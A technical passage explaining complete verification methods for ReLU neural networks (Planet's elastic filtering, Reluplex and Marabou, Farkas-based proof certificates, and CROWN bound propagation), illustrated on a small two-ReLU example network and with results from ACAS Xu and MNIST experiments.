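
All this assumes exact arithmetic. Planet calculates in double precision and guards against rounding errors only by using a margin of 0.0001 when it compares two values. Ehlers considers this margin sufficient for the networks in the experiments, whose weights are well behaved, but it does not guarantee soundness.

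### Elastic filtering

When a linear program has no solution, a few of the chosen phases are usually enough to cause the conflict. If Planet added a clause that forbids a full combination of forty chosen phases, the clause would exclude only assignments that agree on all forty. A clause that forbids a combination of k ReLU phases excludes one in 2^k of all assignments, so each phase that Planet can leave out doubles the number of assignments excluded.

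To find a smaller set, Planet uses *elastic filtering*, a method from Chinneck and Dravnieks's *Locating Minimal Infeasible Constraint Sets in Linear Programs* (1991). It was meant for people who had built a large linear program, found that it had no solution and needed to know which constraints were to blame. Planet applies it only to the phase constraints:

1. Give each unit with a chosen phase a *slack variable* s ≥ 0 that loosens its constraints. For an active ReLU, a ≤ z becomes a ≤ z + s. For an inactive one, the constraints become a ≤ s and z ≤ s.
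2. Solve the program again, minimising a weighted sum of the slack variables. A positive s means that the unit's phase had to give way.
3. Set the largest slack variable to 0, which makes that unit's constraints strict again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the program has no solution.

The units with strict constraints now form an infeasible set on their own, and the conflict clause only has to mention their phases.

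In the example network, suppose that the SAT solver has chosen "1 active, 2 inactive" and that Planet has skipped its initial tightening, so both ReLUs have the bounds −2 and 2. Then a1 = z1 = x1 + x2 is at most 2 and a2 = 0, so y cannot reach 2.5 and the linear program has no solution. With slack variables, the constraints become a1 ≤ z1 + s1, a2 ≤ s2 and z2 ≤ s2. The triangle of ReLU 1 still limits a1 to z1/2 + 1, which is at most 2, so y can reach 2.5 only if a2 ≥ 0.5, which requires s2 ≥ 0.5. The solution with the least slack is s1 = 0 and s2 = 0.5, at x1 = x2 = 1.

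Planet now sets s2 to 0. This leaves no solution, however large s1 is, so the filtering stops with "2 inactive" as the only phase in the conflict. The conflict clause is therefore (p2), which rules out half of all phase assignments.

The resulting set is not always as small as possible. Chinneck (2007), in *Feasibility and Infeasibility in Optimization*, explains that it contains at least one *irreducible* infeasible set, which becomes feasible if any one constraint is removed, but that it may also contain parts of others. When an assignment has two separate conflicts, the filter may make a constraint from one of them strict before it completes the other. A *deletion filter* can remove the extra constraints by dropping each constraint in turn and restoring it only if the rest have a solution. This takes another linear program per constraint, and Ehlers does not mention doing it. Without this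 step, the clause may be longer than necessary, but it is still valid because the last linear program has shown that its phases cannot occur together.

Chinneck's standard method makes every stretched constraint strict at once, and the number of rounds is at most the size of the smallest irreducible set. Planet instead tightens one unit per round, so a clause with twenty phases takes twenty-one linear programs, each only slightly different from the last.

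General-purpose solvers for logic and arithmetic have ways to find small conflicts with less computation. Ehlers suspects that these work less well here because so many constraints come from the relaxation and have nothing to do with the chosen phases. The evidence is that Yices, which uses such a method, was slower than Planet, but the two solvers also differ in other ways. According to Ehlers, filtering makes the clauses much shorter, though the paper does not give their lengths.

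### The example from start to finish

The following table traces the search on the example network, again without initial tightening. It leaves out two shortcuts that Planet takes after feasible checks. The largest y is the maximum the relaxation allows under the chosen phases, and a violation requires y to reach 2.5.

| Phases chosen | Largest y | Result | Clause learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | feasible | – |
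| 1 active | 3 | feasible | – |
| 1 active, 2 inactive | 2 | infeasible | p2 |
| 2 active | 3 | feasible | – |
| 2 active, 1 inactive | 2 | infeasible | p1 |
| 1 active, 2 active | 2 | infeasible | not p1 or not p2 |

After the third check, the SAT solver undoes its choices and permanently sets p2 to true. It then tries ReLU 1 as inactive. By symmetry, this also fails, and filtering again reduces the conflict to a single phase, "1 inactive". In the only remaining assignment, both ReLUs are active, so y = z1 + z2 = 2x1, which is at most 2, and the last linear program has no solution either. The three clauses cannot all be true, so the property is proven.

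The search needed six feasibility checks, plus the programs for filtering, although there are only four complete assignments. Solving one program per assignment would have been faster on such a small network. The clauses save time when there are more ReLUs.

### Using the solution of a feasible program

If the linear program is feasible, the check rules nothing out, but Planet still uses the solution. Any objective works for testing feasibility, and Planet minimises the sum of the outputs of all ReLUs that have no phase yet. The lower boundary of a ReLU's triangle is its true graph, so lowering the outputs tends to move them onto correct values. This is a heuristic, because the solver can also lower the sum by changing the inputs. According to Ehlers, a substantial number of ReLUs often end up with a = max(z, 0).

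For those ReLUs, Planet can determine the phase from the solution. The solution satisfies both the chosen phases and these additional ones, so the larger assignment is also feasible in the relaxation. Planet stores this assignment and doesn't need to solve a linear program if the SAT solver later proposes it or any part of it. In the example with no phases chosen, the linear programming solver may return x1 = x2 = 1, a1 = 2 and a2 = 0.5. ReLU 1 has the correct output there, but ReLU 2 should output 0, so Planet stores "1 active" as feasible.

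The minimum can also yield a new clause. If all the remaining ReLUs were inactive, their outputs would sum to 0, so if the smallest possible sum is positive, at least one of them must be active under the phases chosen so far. In the example, y is the sum of the two outputs and must be at least 2.5, so the first check gives (p1 or p2). With ReLU 1 active, a1 is at most 2, so a2 is at least 0.5, which gives (not p1 or p2). Together the two clauses force ReLU 2 to be active before the solver has tried it as inactive. Planet obtains the second clause only if it solves the program for "1 active" rather than reusing a stored answer.

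As printed, Ehlers's formula for the clause also lists ReLUs that are already fixed as active. Including them would make the clause always true and therefore useless, so the formula must be meant to list only ReLUs without a phase.

Max-pooling units complicate the argument because their outputs also enter the objective, with a tenth of the weight. Planet adds the clause only if every pooling unit's value equals one of its inputs, but as described, this condition is not quite enough. Suppose one solution gives the only open ReLU an output of 0.05 and the only pooling unit an output of 0, while another gives them 0 and 1. The objective is 0.05 for the first and 0.1 for the second, so the solver returns the first. Planet would then wrongly treat the ReLU as necessarily active, although it is inactive in the second solution. Ehlers reports no wrong verdicts, even though the test networks contained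 pooling units, so this may rarely matter in practice.

### The collision-avoidance experiment

The first test network predicts vehicle collisions. Its six inputs are the vehicles' relative position in two dimensions, the speed and starting direction of the second vehicle, and how fast each vehicle turns. It has 40 linear units, a layer of max-pooling units with four inputs each, 19 ReLUs, and two more ReLUs as outputs. Ehlers generated 3,000 training cases by simulation and tested how far all six inputs could change in each of the first 100 without changing the prediction. The search started with the range from 0 to 0.05 and halved it until the distance was known to within 0.002. This took five verification problems per case, or 500 in total.

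The order of the solvers, from slowest to fastest over the whole set, was:

| Solver | Constraints of the relaxation added |
|---|---|
| Gurobi | no |
| Yices | no |
| Yices | yes |
| Planet | built in |
| Gurobi | yes |

Adding the relaxation moved Gurobi from last place to first, so a verifier can get much of the benefit without Planet's search loop. The loop's own contribution is harder to judge because Gurobi is heavily optimised, while Planet solves its linear programs with GLPK, a slower free library. Planet's search might therefore be better than Gurobi's even though Gurobi ranked first. Planet beat Yices when both used the relaxation, but partly because Yices uses exact arithmetic. Ehlers did not test Planet with elastic filtering, implied phases or the additional clauses switched off, so the experiment does not show which of them helps.

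Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, reran the same 500 problems with more solvers. Most solvers, including Planet, solved every problem within about ten seconds. The set is therefore too easy to distinguish between good verifiers, although it did expose errors. Some properties are very close to the border between true and false, and Gurobi without the relaxation returned several counterexamples that were invalid when checked on the network.

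The mixed-integer encoding had the same problem, even with bounds from Planet's relaxation. When Bunel and colleagues used Gurobi to search for any violating solution, it stopped as soon as it found one exactly on the border, and the large constants in the encoding made some of these solutions wrong. When they had it minimise the output instead, so that only a clearly negative output counted as a violation, it solved all 500 correctly.

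Bunel and colleagues also provide better evidence for the value of the relaxation. On 188 properties of the ACAS Xu networks, they ran Gurobi on the same encoding, changing only whether the bounds came from interval arithmetic or from Planet's relaxation. Gurobi was much slower with the interval bounds.

### The MNIST experiment

The second network recognises handwritten digits with 95.05% accuracy. Ehlers had to simplify a standard design because a single linear program for the original network took more than 30 minutes. The simplified version has 784 inputs, a convolutional layer of 507 linear units, 48 max-pooling units with 16 inputs each, and 18 ReLUs, ten of which are the outputs. Ehlers counts 1,341 nodes, though the listed layers add up to 1,357.

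Each pooling unit has 16 phases and each ReLU has two, so there are 16^48 · 2^18 = 2^192 · 2^18 = 2^210 complete assignments. Ehlers gives 2^162, which would be right if each pooling unit had only eight phases.

Planet had to solve two kinds of problem on this network. The first was to find any image that the network classifies as a 2 with a score exceeding every other digit's by a given margin. The second was to check whether noise could make the network classify a particular image of a 3 as a 4, with all pixels within three of the border held fixed.

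| Question | Answer | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Image of a 2 with a margin of 20 | found | 4 min 25 s |
| Margin of 30 | found | 32 min 35 s |
| Margin of 35 | none within the limit | 4 h |
| Margin of 50 | proven impossible | 4 min 41 s |
| 3 becomes 4 if each pixel changes by up to 8% | proven impossible | 1 min 47 s |
| Each pixel changes by up to 12% | none within the limit | 4 h |
| Changes to neighbouring pixels differ by up to 5% | proven impossible | 9 min 2 s |

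The largest margin the network can produce is between 30 and 50, and the problem gets harder near that value. When the required margin is far too high, a loose relaxation is enough to rule it out. When it is low, many images satisfy it and the search soon finds one. In between, the relaxation is too loose for a proof, but counterexamples are rare or do not exist. Bunel and colleagues saw the same pattern when they varied the margin on their own MNIST networks. Small margins were hard for every solver they tested, so the pattern is not specific to Planet.

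Gurobi did not solve the problem with a margin of 35 within four hours either, even with the relaxation added. The relaxation was decisive on the collision problems, but here neither search method could make up for its looseness. In the run with changes of up to 12%, Planet's conflict clauses were long, and each excluded only a small part of the search space. Ehlers takes this as a sign that the problem itself is difficult.

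The last row of the table uses a different noise model, meant to resemble stains on scanned paper. A pixel may change a lot, but only if its neighbours change by a similar amount. These conditions are linear inequalities between inputs, so the specification can include them without changing the method. Planet finished the proof even though many pixels could change by much more than 12%. Such restrictions can make a problem easier because they exclude the sharp, irregular patterns that a limit on each pixel allows.

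### Where Planet falls behind

Planet builds its relaxation once, before the search. When the SAT solver fixes a phase, that ReLU's triangle becomes a segment, but the other triangles stay the same, even though the new phase would often allow tighter bounds for them. Leaving them unchanged makes each check very fast. On ACAS Xu properties, Bunel and colleagues measured an average of 0.0015 seconds per step of Planet's search. Their own method also splits on ReLU phases and uses the same triangles, but it recomputes all the bounds after every split. Its steps took 1.69 seconds, more than a thousand times as long, but it solved far more properties than Planet in the same time because it needed far fewer steps.

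Part of this difference may come from the software. The journal version of the study, *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019), notes that Planet and Reluplex used GLPK, while all the other methods used the potentially faster Gurobi. But a faster solver would mainly shorten Planet's steps, which were already short, and would not reduce their number.

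Planet was weakest on properties that are false. It found no counterexamples on the ACAS Xu networks within the two-hour limit, although Bunel and colleagues' own methods found them quickly. Each feasible linear program gives Planet a concrete input, but Planet never runs the network on that input to check whether it is a counterexample. It reports a counterexample only once the search has fixed the phase of every unit, which on these networks means all 300 ReLUs.

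## Repairing violated ReLUs with the simplex method, and proving infeasibility

Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in the same year as Planet, can sometimes find a counterexample without fixing the phase of any unit, whereas Planet must fix every phase before it can report one. Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm to correct wrong ReLU outputs much as it corrects variables that are outside their bounds.

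### How Reluplex repairs a ReLU

When simplex only checks whether a set of linear constraints has a solution, it keeps a current value for every variable and divides the variables into *basic* and *non-basic* ones. Each equation expresses one basic variable as a weighted sum of non-basic variables. The solver changes the non-basic variables directly and computes the basic ones from the equations, so the equations hold at every step, but some values may lie outside their bounds. To correct a basic variable, the solver performs a *pivot*, which swaps its role with that of a non-basic variable whose bounds allow the needed change, and then sets the corrected variable to the bound it violated. If no non-basic variable's bounds allow the needed change, the constraints have no solution.

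Reluplex treats each ReLU's input z and output a as separate variables and temporarily allows a to differ from max(z, 0). Once all values are within their bounds, it picks a violated ReLU and either sets a to max(z, 0) or sets z to a. This can push other variables out of bounds, so the solver brings them back within bounds before repairing the next ReLU. When all bounds and ReLU constraints hold, the current values are a counterexample.

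Suppose that the property for the example network is that y stays below 1.5, which is false. Reluplex looks for values with y ≥ 1.5 and starts with every variable at 0:

| Step | x1 | x2 | z1 | a1 | z2 | a2 | y | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 1.5 |
| Raise y to 1.5 by raising a1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | a1 should be 0 |
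| Set z1 to 1.5 by raising x2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | x2 is above 1 |
| Lower x2 to 1 and raise x1 to keep z1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | none |

The network really does output 1.5 for the input (0.5, 1), and Reluplex found this counterexample without choosing a phase.

Repairs can also repeat in a cycle. At the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0, z1 and z2 are both 1. Under the original limit of 2.5, if y is 2.5 and a2 is 1, then a1 is 1.5, which is 0.5 too high. Setting a1 to 1 while y stays at 2.5 raises a2 to 1.5, and setting a2 back to 1 returns a1 to 1.5. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs of each ReLU and, when a count reaches five, splits the problem into two cases, one for each phase of that ReLU. Katz and colleagues chose this threshold by experiment. Together with a standard rule for choosing pivots, the splitting guarantees that the search ends.

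Many ReLUs never need a split, because Reluplex tightens bounds as it searches. It applies interval arithmetic to the current equations, and the new bounds can fix a ReLU's phase. In the example, the same backward reasoning that Planet uses shows that y ≥ 2.5 makes both ReLUs active. Then y = 2x1, which cannot reach 2.5. If the bounds of a variable contradict each other, Reluplex goes back to the split that caused the contradiction. For instance, if the fifth of eight splits caused it, Reluplex drops the last three without exploring their other phases.

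### The ACAS Xu results

The table shows Katz and colleagues' results for all ten ACAS Xu properties. Some properties apply to most of the networks, and others to only one. Each time is the total for all networks in that row, and COC stands for "clear of conflict".

| Property | Networks | Result | Time | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, slow intruder: COC score below a fixed limit | 41 | proven | 110 h | 1,522,384 |
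| | 4 | timeout | | |
| 2. Distant, slow intruder: COC not the worst | 35 | violated | 23 h | 284,515 |
| | 1 | proven | 8 min | 88,388 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and closing in: not COC | 42 | proven | 7.8 h | 52,080 |
| 4. Intruder ahead, flying away more slowly: not COC | 42 | proven | 3.5 h | 23,940 |
| 5. Intruder near, from the left: strong right | 1 | proven | 5.4 h | 58,914 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: COC | 1 | proven | 50 h | 548,496 |
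| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | timeout | | |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": COC or weak left | 1 | violated | 11 h | 116,697 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": strong left | 1 | proven | 28 h | 227,002 |
| 10. Intruder far away: COC | 1 | proven | 5.5 h | 88,520 |

Reluplex decided 166 of the 171 cases. For every property, the splits were nested at most 69 levels deep on average, far fewer than the 300 ReLUs would allow. The running time depended heavily on the size of the input region. For one arbitrary input, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that the advisory stays the same within a distance of 0.01, and four hours for a distance of 0.1.

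General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex, which solved each of eight simple queries, all of which had solutions, in 2 to 93 seconds. With four hours per query, Gurobi solved three, Yices and MathSAT solved two each, and CVC4 and Z3 solved none. The comparison was not entirely fair to Gurobi, because its encoding used one very large constant for every ReLU instead of the bounds l and u. Tjeng and colleagues' tests showed how much loose bounds slow such a solver.

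In 2017, the ACAS Xu networks were about ten times larger than any that earlier tools could verify, but Reluplex's running times are now only of historical interest. Reluplex took 50 hours on property 6 alone. VNN-COMP still uses ACAS Xu networks, and according to Ladner and colleagues, the time limits for all instances of a benchmark may add up to no more than six hours.

### Marabou and the sum of infeasibilities

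Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, began as a re-implementation of it. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes the current version, which reads networks in the standard ONNX format and can produce proofs. Marabou has its own simplex solver but can use Gurobi instead, and it computes initial bounds with DeepPoly, a fast bound propagation method.

Reluplex repairs one ReLU at a time, and each repair can undo another. Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*, added a method to Marabou that reduces the violation of all ReLUs together. It starts from the triangle relaxation and measures the violation of a ReLU as

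min(a − z, a).

The term a − z is the error if the ReLU is active, and a is the error if it is inactive. Since the relaxation requires a ≥ z and a ≥ 0, the smaller error is never negative, and it is zero exactly when a = max(z, 0). The objective, the *sum of infeasibilities*, adds up the smaller error of every ReLU. A solution of the relaxation with a sum of zero is therefore a counterexample.

A linear program cannot minimise this sum because each term contains a "min". The method therefore proposes a complete phase assignment and replaces each "min" with a − z if the ReLU is active or a if it is inactive. This makes the sum linear, so a linear program can find its smallest value c, called the cost of the assignment. Planet imposes the chosen phases as constraints, so an infeasible linear program only rules out those phases. Here the phases affect only the objective, and c also measures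 how far the assignment is from producing a counterexample.

The method then flips the phase of one randomly chosen ReLU and solves the linear program again to get a new cost c′. It accepts the change with probability

min(1, e^(−β(c′ − c))).

The search always accepts a change that doesn't raise the cost. It sometimes accepts a higher cost, which lets it escape from assignments that no single flip improves. Wu and colleagues set β to 10, so the search accepts an increase of 0.1 with probability 37%, but an increase of 1 with probability of only about 1 in 22,000.

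The example network has four assignments, with these costs:

| Proposed phases | Cost if y ≥ 1.5 | Cost if y ≥ 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| both inactive | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 active, 2 inactive | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 inactive, 2 active | 0 | 0.5 |
| both active | 0 | 0.5 |

With the limit of 1.5, if both ReLUs start inactive, making either one active gives a counterexample. With the limit of 2.5, the cost never falls below 0.5, which is the error that Reluplex moved back and forth between a1 and a2. Trying every assignment would prove the property here but is impractical on a large network, so after two rejected changes the verifier splits on a ReLU and repeats the procedure in both cases. It proves a property by showing that the relaxation has no solution in any remaining case.

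The method also uses the costs to choose which ReLU to split on. Each time it flips a ReLU, it updates a running average of how much flipping that ReLU changes the cost. It then splits on the ReLU with the largest average, except near the top of the search tree, where it has too little data and uses a fixed order.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on 990 problems from eleven image networks, with an hour per problem on one processor thread:

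| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Marabou's search without the new objective | 463 |
| ERAN, an earlier complete verifier (better of two versions) | 663 |
| Gurobi with the mixed-integer encoding | 673 |
| Sum of infeasibilities, same splitting rule as the search without it | 711 |
| Sum of infeasibilities, new splitting rule | 730 |

The new objective accounts for most of the increase from 463 to 711, since both versions start from the same bounds and split by the same rule. But the baseline was weak, and the best version solved only 57 more problems than the mixed-integer encoding, and seven fewer on the smallest MNIST network. Wu and colleagues did not test GPU verifiers, such as α,β-CROWN, because their own program runs on CPUs.

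The method is good at finding counterexamples. In 53% of 120 MNIST cases, it found a smaller adversarial change than AutoAttack, a leading attack program, and these changes were on average 26% smaller. It can also help prove true properties. When the verifier allowed four rejected changes before a split instead of one, the average number of cases it had to examine fell from 12,948 to 5,586. Wu and colleagues attribute this to bounds that the simplex solver derives while it minimises the cost. The average time still rose from 98 to 108 seconds, and was shortest with a limit of three.

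### Farkas' lemma

A counterexample is easy to check, but a verdict that none exists depends on a long series of floating-point calculations inside the verifier. For linear constraints, a short certificate can confirm such a verdict. *Farkas' lemma* states that a set of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when some choice of non-negative multipliers makes the inequalities add up to a false statement. Consider

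- x1 ≤ 1
- −2x1 ≤ −2.5

When both ReLUs in the example network are active, y = 2x1 and a violation needs y ≥ 2.5, so the two remaining inequalities are x1 ≤ 1 and −2x1 ≤ −2.5. Multiplying the first by 2 and adding the second gives 0 ≤ −0.5, so no value of x1 satisfies both. The multipliers 2 and 1 are the certificate of infeasibility. By Farkas' lemma, such multipliers exist for every infeasible set of linear inequalities.

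In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Isac, Barrett and colleagues adapted the lemma to simplex solvers, whose constraints are equations together with bounds on the variables. A certificate has one multiplier for each equation, which may be negative. The checker multiplies each equation by its multiplier and adds the results to get a weighted sum of variables that must equal 0. It then replaces each variable with whichever of its bounds makes the sum larger. If the result is still negative, the constraints have no solution. Producing the multipliers takes little extra work, because every equation that simplex derives is a sum of multiples of the original ones, and the solver only has to keep track of these multiples.

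### From certificates to a proof for the network

A certificate covers only linear constraints, so the verifier needs one for each case in which its search ended. Isac and colleagues arrange the certificates in a *proof tree* that copies the search. Each branching point is a split on a ReLU, and each leaf holds a certificate. The example network has three equations, and each active ReLU adds another:

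- E1: x1 + x2 − z1 = 0
- E2: x1 − x2 − z2 = 0
- E3: a1 + a2 − y = 0
- E4: z1 − a1 = 0, if ReLU 1 is active
- E5: z2 − a2 = 0, if ReLU 2 is active

An inactive ReLU has the bounds a = 0 and z ≤ 0 instead. A proof that y cannot reach 2.5 could look like this:

```
start                      lemma: a2 ≤ 2, because z2 ≤ 2
|
+-- ReLU 1 inactive        E3
|                          a1 + a2 - y       ≤ 0 + 2 - 2.5      = -0.5
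|
+-- ReLU 1 active
    |
    +-- ReLU 2 inactive    E1 + E3 + E4
    |                      x1 + x2 + a2 - y  ≤ 1 + 1 + 0 - 2.5  = -0.5
    |
    +-- ReLU 2 active      E1 + E2 + E3 + E4 + E5
                           2x1 - y           ≤ 2 - 2.5          = -0.5
```

Each sum on the left would have to be 0, but it is at most −0.5. The two cases at each split cover all possibilities, so no counterexample exists.

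The *lemma* at the top is necessary because no equation connects a2 to z2 until ReLU 2 has a phase. E2 gives z2 ≤ 2, but deriving a2 ≤ 2 from that bound uses a2 = max(z2, 0). The proof therefore stores the new bound, the certificate for z2 ≤ 2, and the name of the rule that connects them. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

Bounds that follow from equations alone do not need lemmas. A solver may tighten bounds many thousands of times, and most of these bounds are not used in the final contradiction, so storing a proof for each would waste memory. Marabou instead keeps one set of multipliers for the current lower bound of each variable and one for its upper bound. When it derives a bound from other derived bounds, it combines their multipliers. For example, if ReLU 1 is active, E1 gives z1 ≤ 2, and E4 then gives a1 ≤ 2. The second bound has a multiplier of 1 for both E1 and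 E4. Their sum is x1 + x2 − a1 = 0, which gives a1 ≤ 2 directly from the bounds on the inputs.

The same property can have very different proofs. With four lemmas, the example needs no split. The bounds a1 ≤ 2 and a2 ≤ 2 imply that both ReLUs are active, and the certificate in the last leaf then completes the proof.

To check a tree, the program first confirms that the tree starts from the right network and specification. It then visits the branches in turn, checks that every split covers both phases of a ReLU in the network, and tests each lemma and certificate. None of these steps requires search or division.

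### What proofs cost

Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou and ran it on four properties of each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Marabou reported 113 of the 180 properties as proven. The proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, or about 13,000 per property. Producing them increased Marabou's running time by 5.7% on average. Checking them took an average of 66.5% less time than solving the original problems.

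The checker accepted every leaf in 97 of the 113 proofs. It rejected 77 leaves in the others, probably because of rounding errors. Isac and colleagues passed these leaves to cvc5, a general-purpose solver that uses exact arithmetic, which took under 20 seconds per leaf to confirm that none had a solution. Marabou's verdicts were therefore correct despite the faulty certificates. Exact solvers are far too slow for whole networks, but they can handle the few small cases in which a fast verifier makes a numerical error.

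Isac and colleagues had to switch off several of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds because the proofs did not support them yet, and the low overhead of 5.7% does not include any time this may have added. The proofs also do not cover Marabou's preprocessing, which simplifies the problem before proof production starts. According to *Marabou 2.0*, proof production still worked with only some of the tool's features in 2024.

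The number of leaves is harder to control than the work each one requires. If every true property had a proof of polynomial size, then NP would equal coNP, which is an open question. Some proofs can still become much smaller. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) includes an example in which a lemma at the root makes all splits unnecessary, so the tree has a single node. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) replaces the network with a simpler one whose possible outputs include all those of the original. If the property fails on the simpler network, the method refines that network and tries again. It produces a proof only after a verifier has succeeded, so the earlier attempts can use any verifier. One part of the final proof shows that the property holds for the simpler network, and the other shows that this network's possible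 outputs include all those of the original.

### Verifying the checker

A proof is only as reliable as the program that checks it. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that verifiers are usually too complex to verify directly, but that a checker is simple enough to verify. Marabou's first checker was part of Marabou. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) presents a separate one in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover and exact arithmetic. Because exact arithmetic is slower, that checker offers several modes that trade reliability against speed. The proof of the checker's correctness was still incomplete.

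*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) proves the core of the checker sound within Imandra, meaning that if the checker accepts a certificate, the verification problem has no solution. Marabou writes its certificates in a different form, and the paper shows by hand that a program can always convert them. Because the checker tests the converted certificate, a mistake in the conversion could make it reject a valid certificate but not accept a wrong one. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls the checker the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

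*PICID* (2025) translates Marabou's proofs into Alethe, a format for general-purpose solvers that combine logic and arithmetic. Each leaf of the proof tree becomes an application of Farkas' lemma followed by logical steps. Marabou tests each certificate before writing it. If the test fails, Marabou marks the certificate for an external solver, which can repair the proof or reveal an error in the verification. PICID also learns clauses from the proofs to speed up the search.

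VNN-COMP does not require proofs yet, although Ladner and colleagues name them as a long-term goal. Under the 2026 rules, a tool that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, but a tool that reports a property as proven does not have to supply any evidence. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong "proven" and gains 10 for a correct answer, but the organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so they can detect the error only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Marabou was not among the 13 tools that year. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* lists certified checking for other verifiers as future work.

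## Propagating linear bounds through the network

Most current verifiers compute the bulk of their bounds by *bound propagation* instead of with an LP solver. Bound propagation carries linear inequalities from layer to layer and consists mainly of matrix products. A graphics processor (GPU) computes these products quickly and can handle hundreds of subproblems in one batch because they all share the network's weights. Linear programs are harder to batch because simplex takes a different sequence of steps on each one. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) notes that LP solvers usually run on the CPU. A verifier that processes thousands of subproblems on a GPU would spend much of its time waiting for the LP solver.

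### The CROWN backward pass

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, which starts at the output and works back to the inputs. Suppose the verifier already has bounds l and u for every hidden ReLU. To find an upper bound on the output y, it takes these steps:

1. Write y in terms of the last hidden layer's outputs, as y = c1·a1 + c2·a2 + … + d.
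2. Replace every a with a linear function of its z. An active ReLU has a = z and an inactive one has a = 0. For an unstable ReLU with a positive coefficient c, use the upper edge of the triangle, a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). If c is negative, use a line below the graph, a ≥ αz, with a slope α between 0 and 1.
3. Replace every z with its weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and collect the terms.
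4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the inputs are left.
5. Set each input with a positive coefficient to its largest allowed value and each input with a negative coefficient to its smallest.

The sign of c matters in step 2 because an upper bound must be at least the largest possible value of c·a. If c is negative, the largest value occurs where a is smallest.

To write this as a formula, let s and t be the slope and the constant of the line that replaces a ReLU. The upper edge has s = u/(u − l) and t = −ul/(u − l), and the lower line has s = α and t = 0. Steps 2 and 3 then turn the coefficients c and the constant d into

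- c′_i = Σ_j c_j · s_j · W_ji
- d′ = d + Σ_j c_j · (s_j · b_j + t_j)

where W_ji is the weight from unit i of the previous layer to ReLU j, and b_j is the bias of ReLU j. At the inputs, the verifier has an inequality y ≤ Σ_i g_i · x_i + d. If each input x_i lies within ε of a centre p_i, the worst corner of the box gives

y ≤ Σ_i g_i · p_i + ε · Σ_i |g_i| + d.

For a lower bound, the two lines in step 2 change places and the verifier subtracts the ε term instead of adding it.

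In the example network, y = a1 + a2, so both coefficients are 1 and CROWN bounds each ReLU by its upper edge. Substituting again gives y ≤ x1 + 2, which has a maximum of 3 over the input box. The linear program gives the same bound, but CROWN computes it with only a few multiplications.

The worst corner is also a candidate counterexample. Li and colleagues run the network on it, which takes almost no computation because the coefficients g are already known. The network outputs 2 at the corner with x1 = 1, so this corner would be a real counterexample if the property were that y stays below 1.5, but it is not one for the limit of 2.5.

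The same procedure computes the bounds l and u. Interval arithmetic is enough for the first hidden layer. For each later layer in turn, the verifier treats each z as an output and runs a backward pass from it. It handles all units of a layer together by putting their coefficients in the rows of a matrix, so step 3 becomes a matrix product. For m layers with n units each, Zhang and colleagues give the total running time as O(m²n³), because each layer needs a pass back through up to m others and each step multiplies two n × n matrices. Their program bounded networks with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one CPU core.

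### Choosing the slope

The lower line αz is valid for every α between 0 and 1. If z is positive, αz is at most z, and if z is negative, αz is at most 0, so the line never rises above the ReLU's graph. The choice of α therefore affects only how tight the bound is.

It makes a large difference in the example. For the lower bound on y, both coefficients are positive and both ReLUs get the line αz, which gives y ≥ α(z1 + z2) = 2αx1. The worst corner has x1 = −1:

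| α | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|
| 1 | −2 |
| 0.5 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 |

The true minimum is 0, so only α = 0 gives the exact answer. CROWN sets α to 1 if u is at least as large as −l and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the graph. Here u and −l are both 2, so the rule gives α = 1, the worst choice. The rule can fail like this because the area under one ReLU does not depend on how the rest of the network uses its output.

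No fixed slope is best for every quantity. For a lower bound on y − 2x1, the same substitution gives 2(α − 1)x1. With α = 1 the bound is 0, which is again exact, while α = 0 gives −2.

CROWN's rule still works better on average than the fixed formula of an earlier method, Fast-Lin, which gives the lower line the same slope as the upper edge, α = u/(u − l). Zhang and colleagues measured the largest pixel change for which each method could prove robustness. CROWN's value was 21% larger on a four-layer MNIST network and 26% larger on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, but CROWN took roughly twice as long.

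*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents a method, now known as α-CROWN, that searches for good slopes. After each backward pass, the method computes the gradient of the bound with respect to each α, moves the slopes a small step in the direction that improves the bound, and clips them to the range from 0 to 1. In the example, the lower bound with a common slope is −2α. Starting from α = 1, each step lowers α until it reaches 0 and the bound is exact. The bound is sound at every step, so the verifier can stop at any time.

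Xu and colleagues print the lower bound as a minimum over α, which would select the worst slope. It must be a maximum, as Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) restate it in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*.

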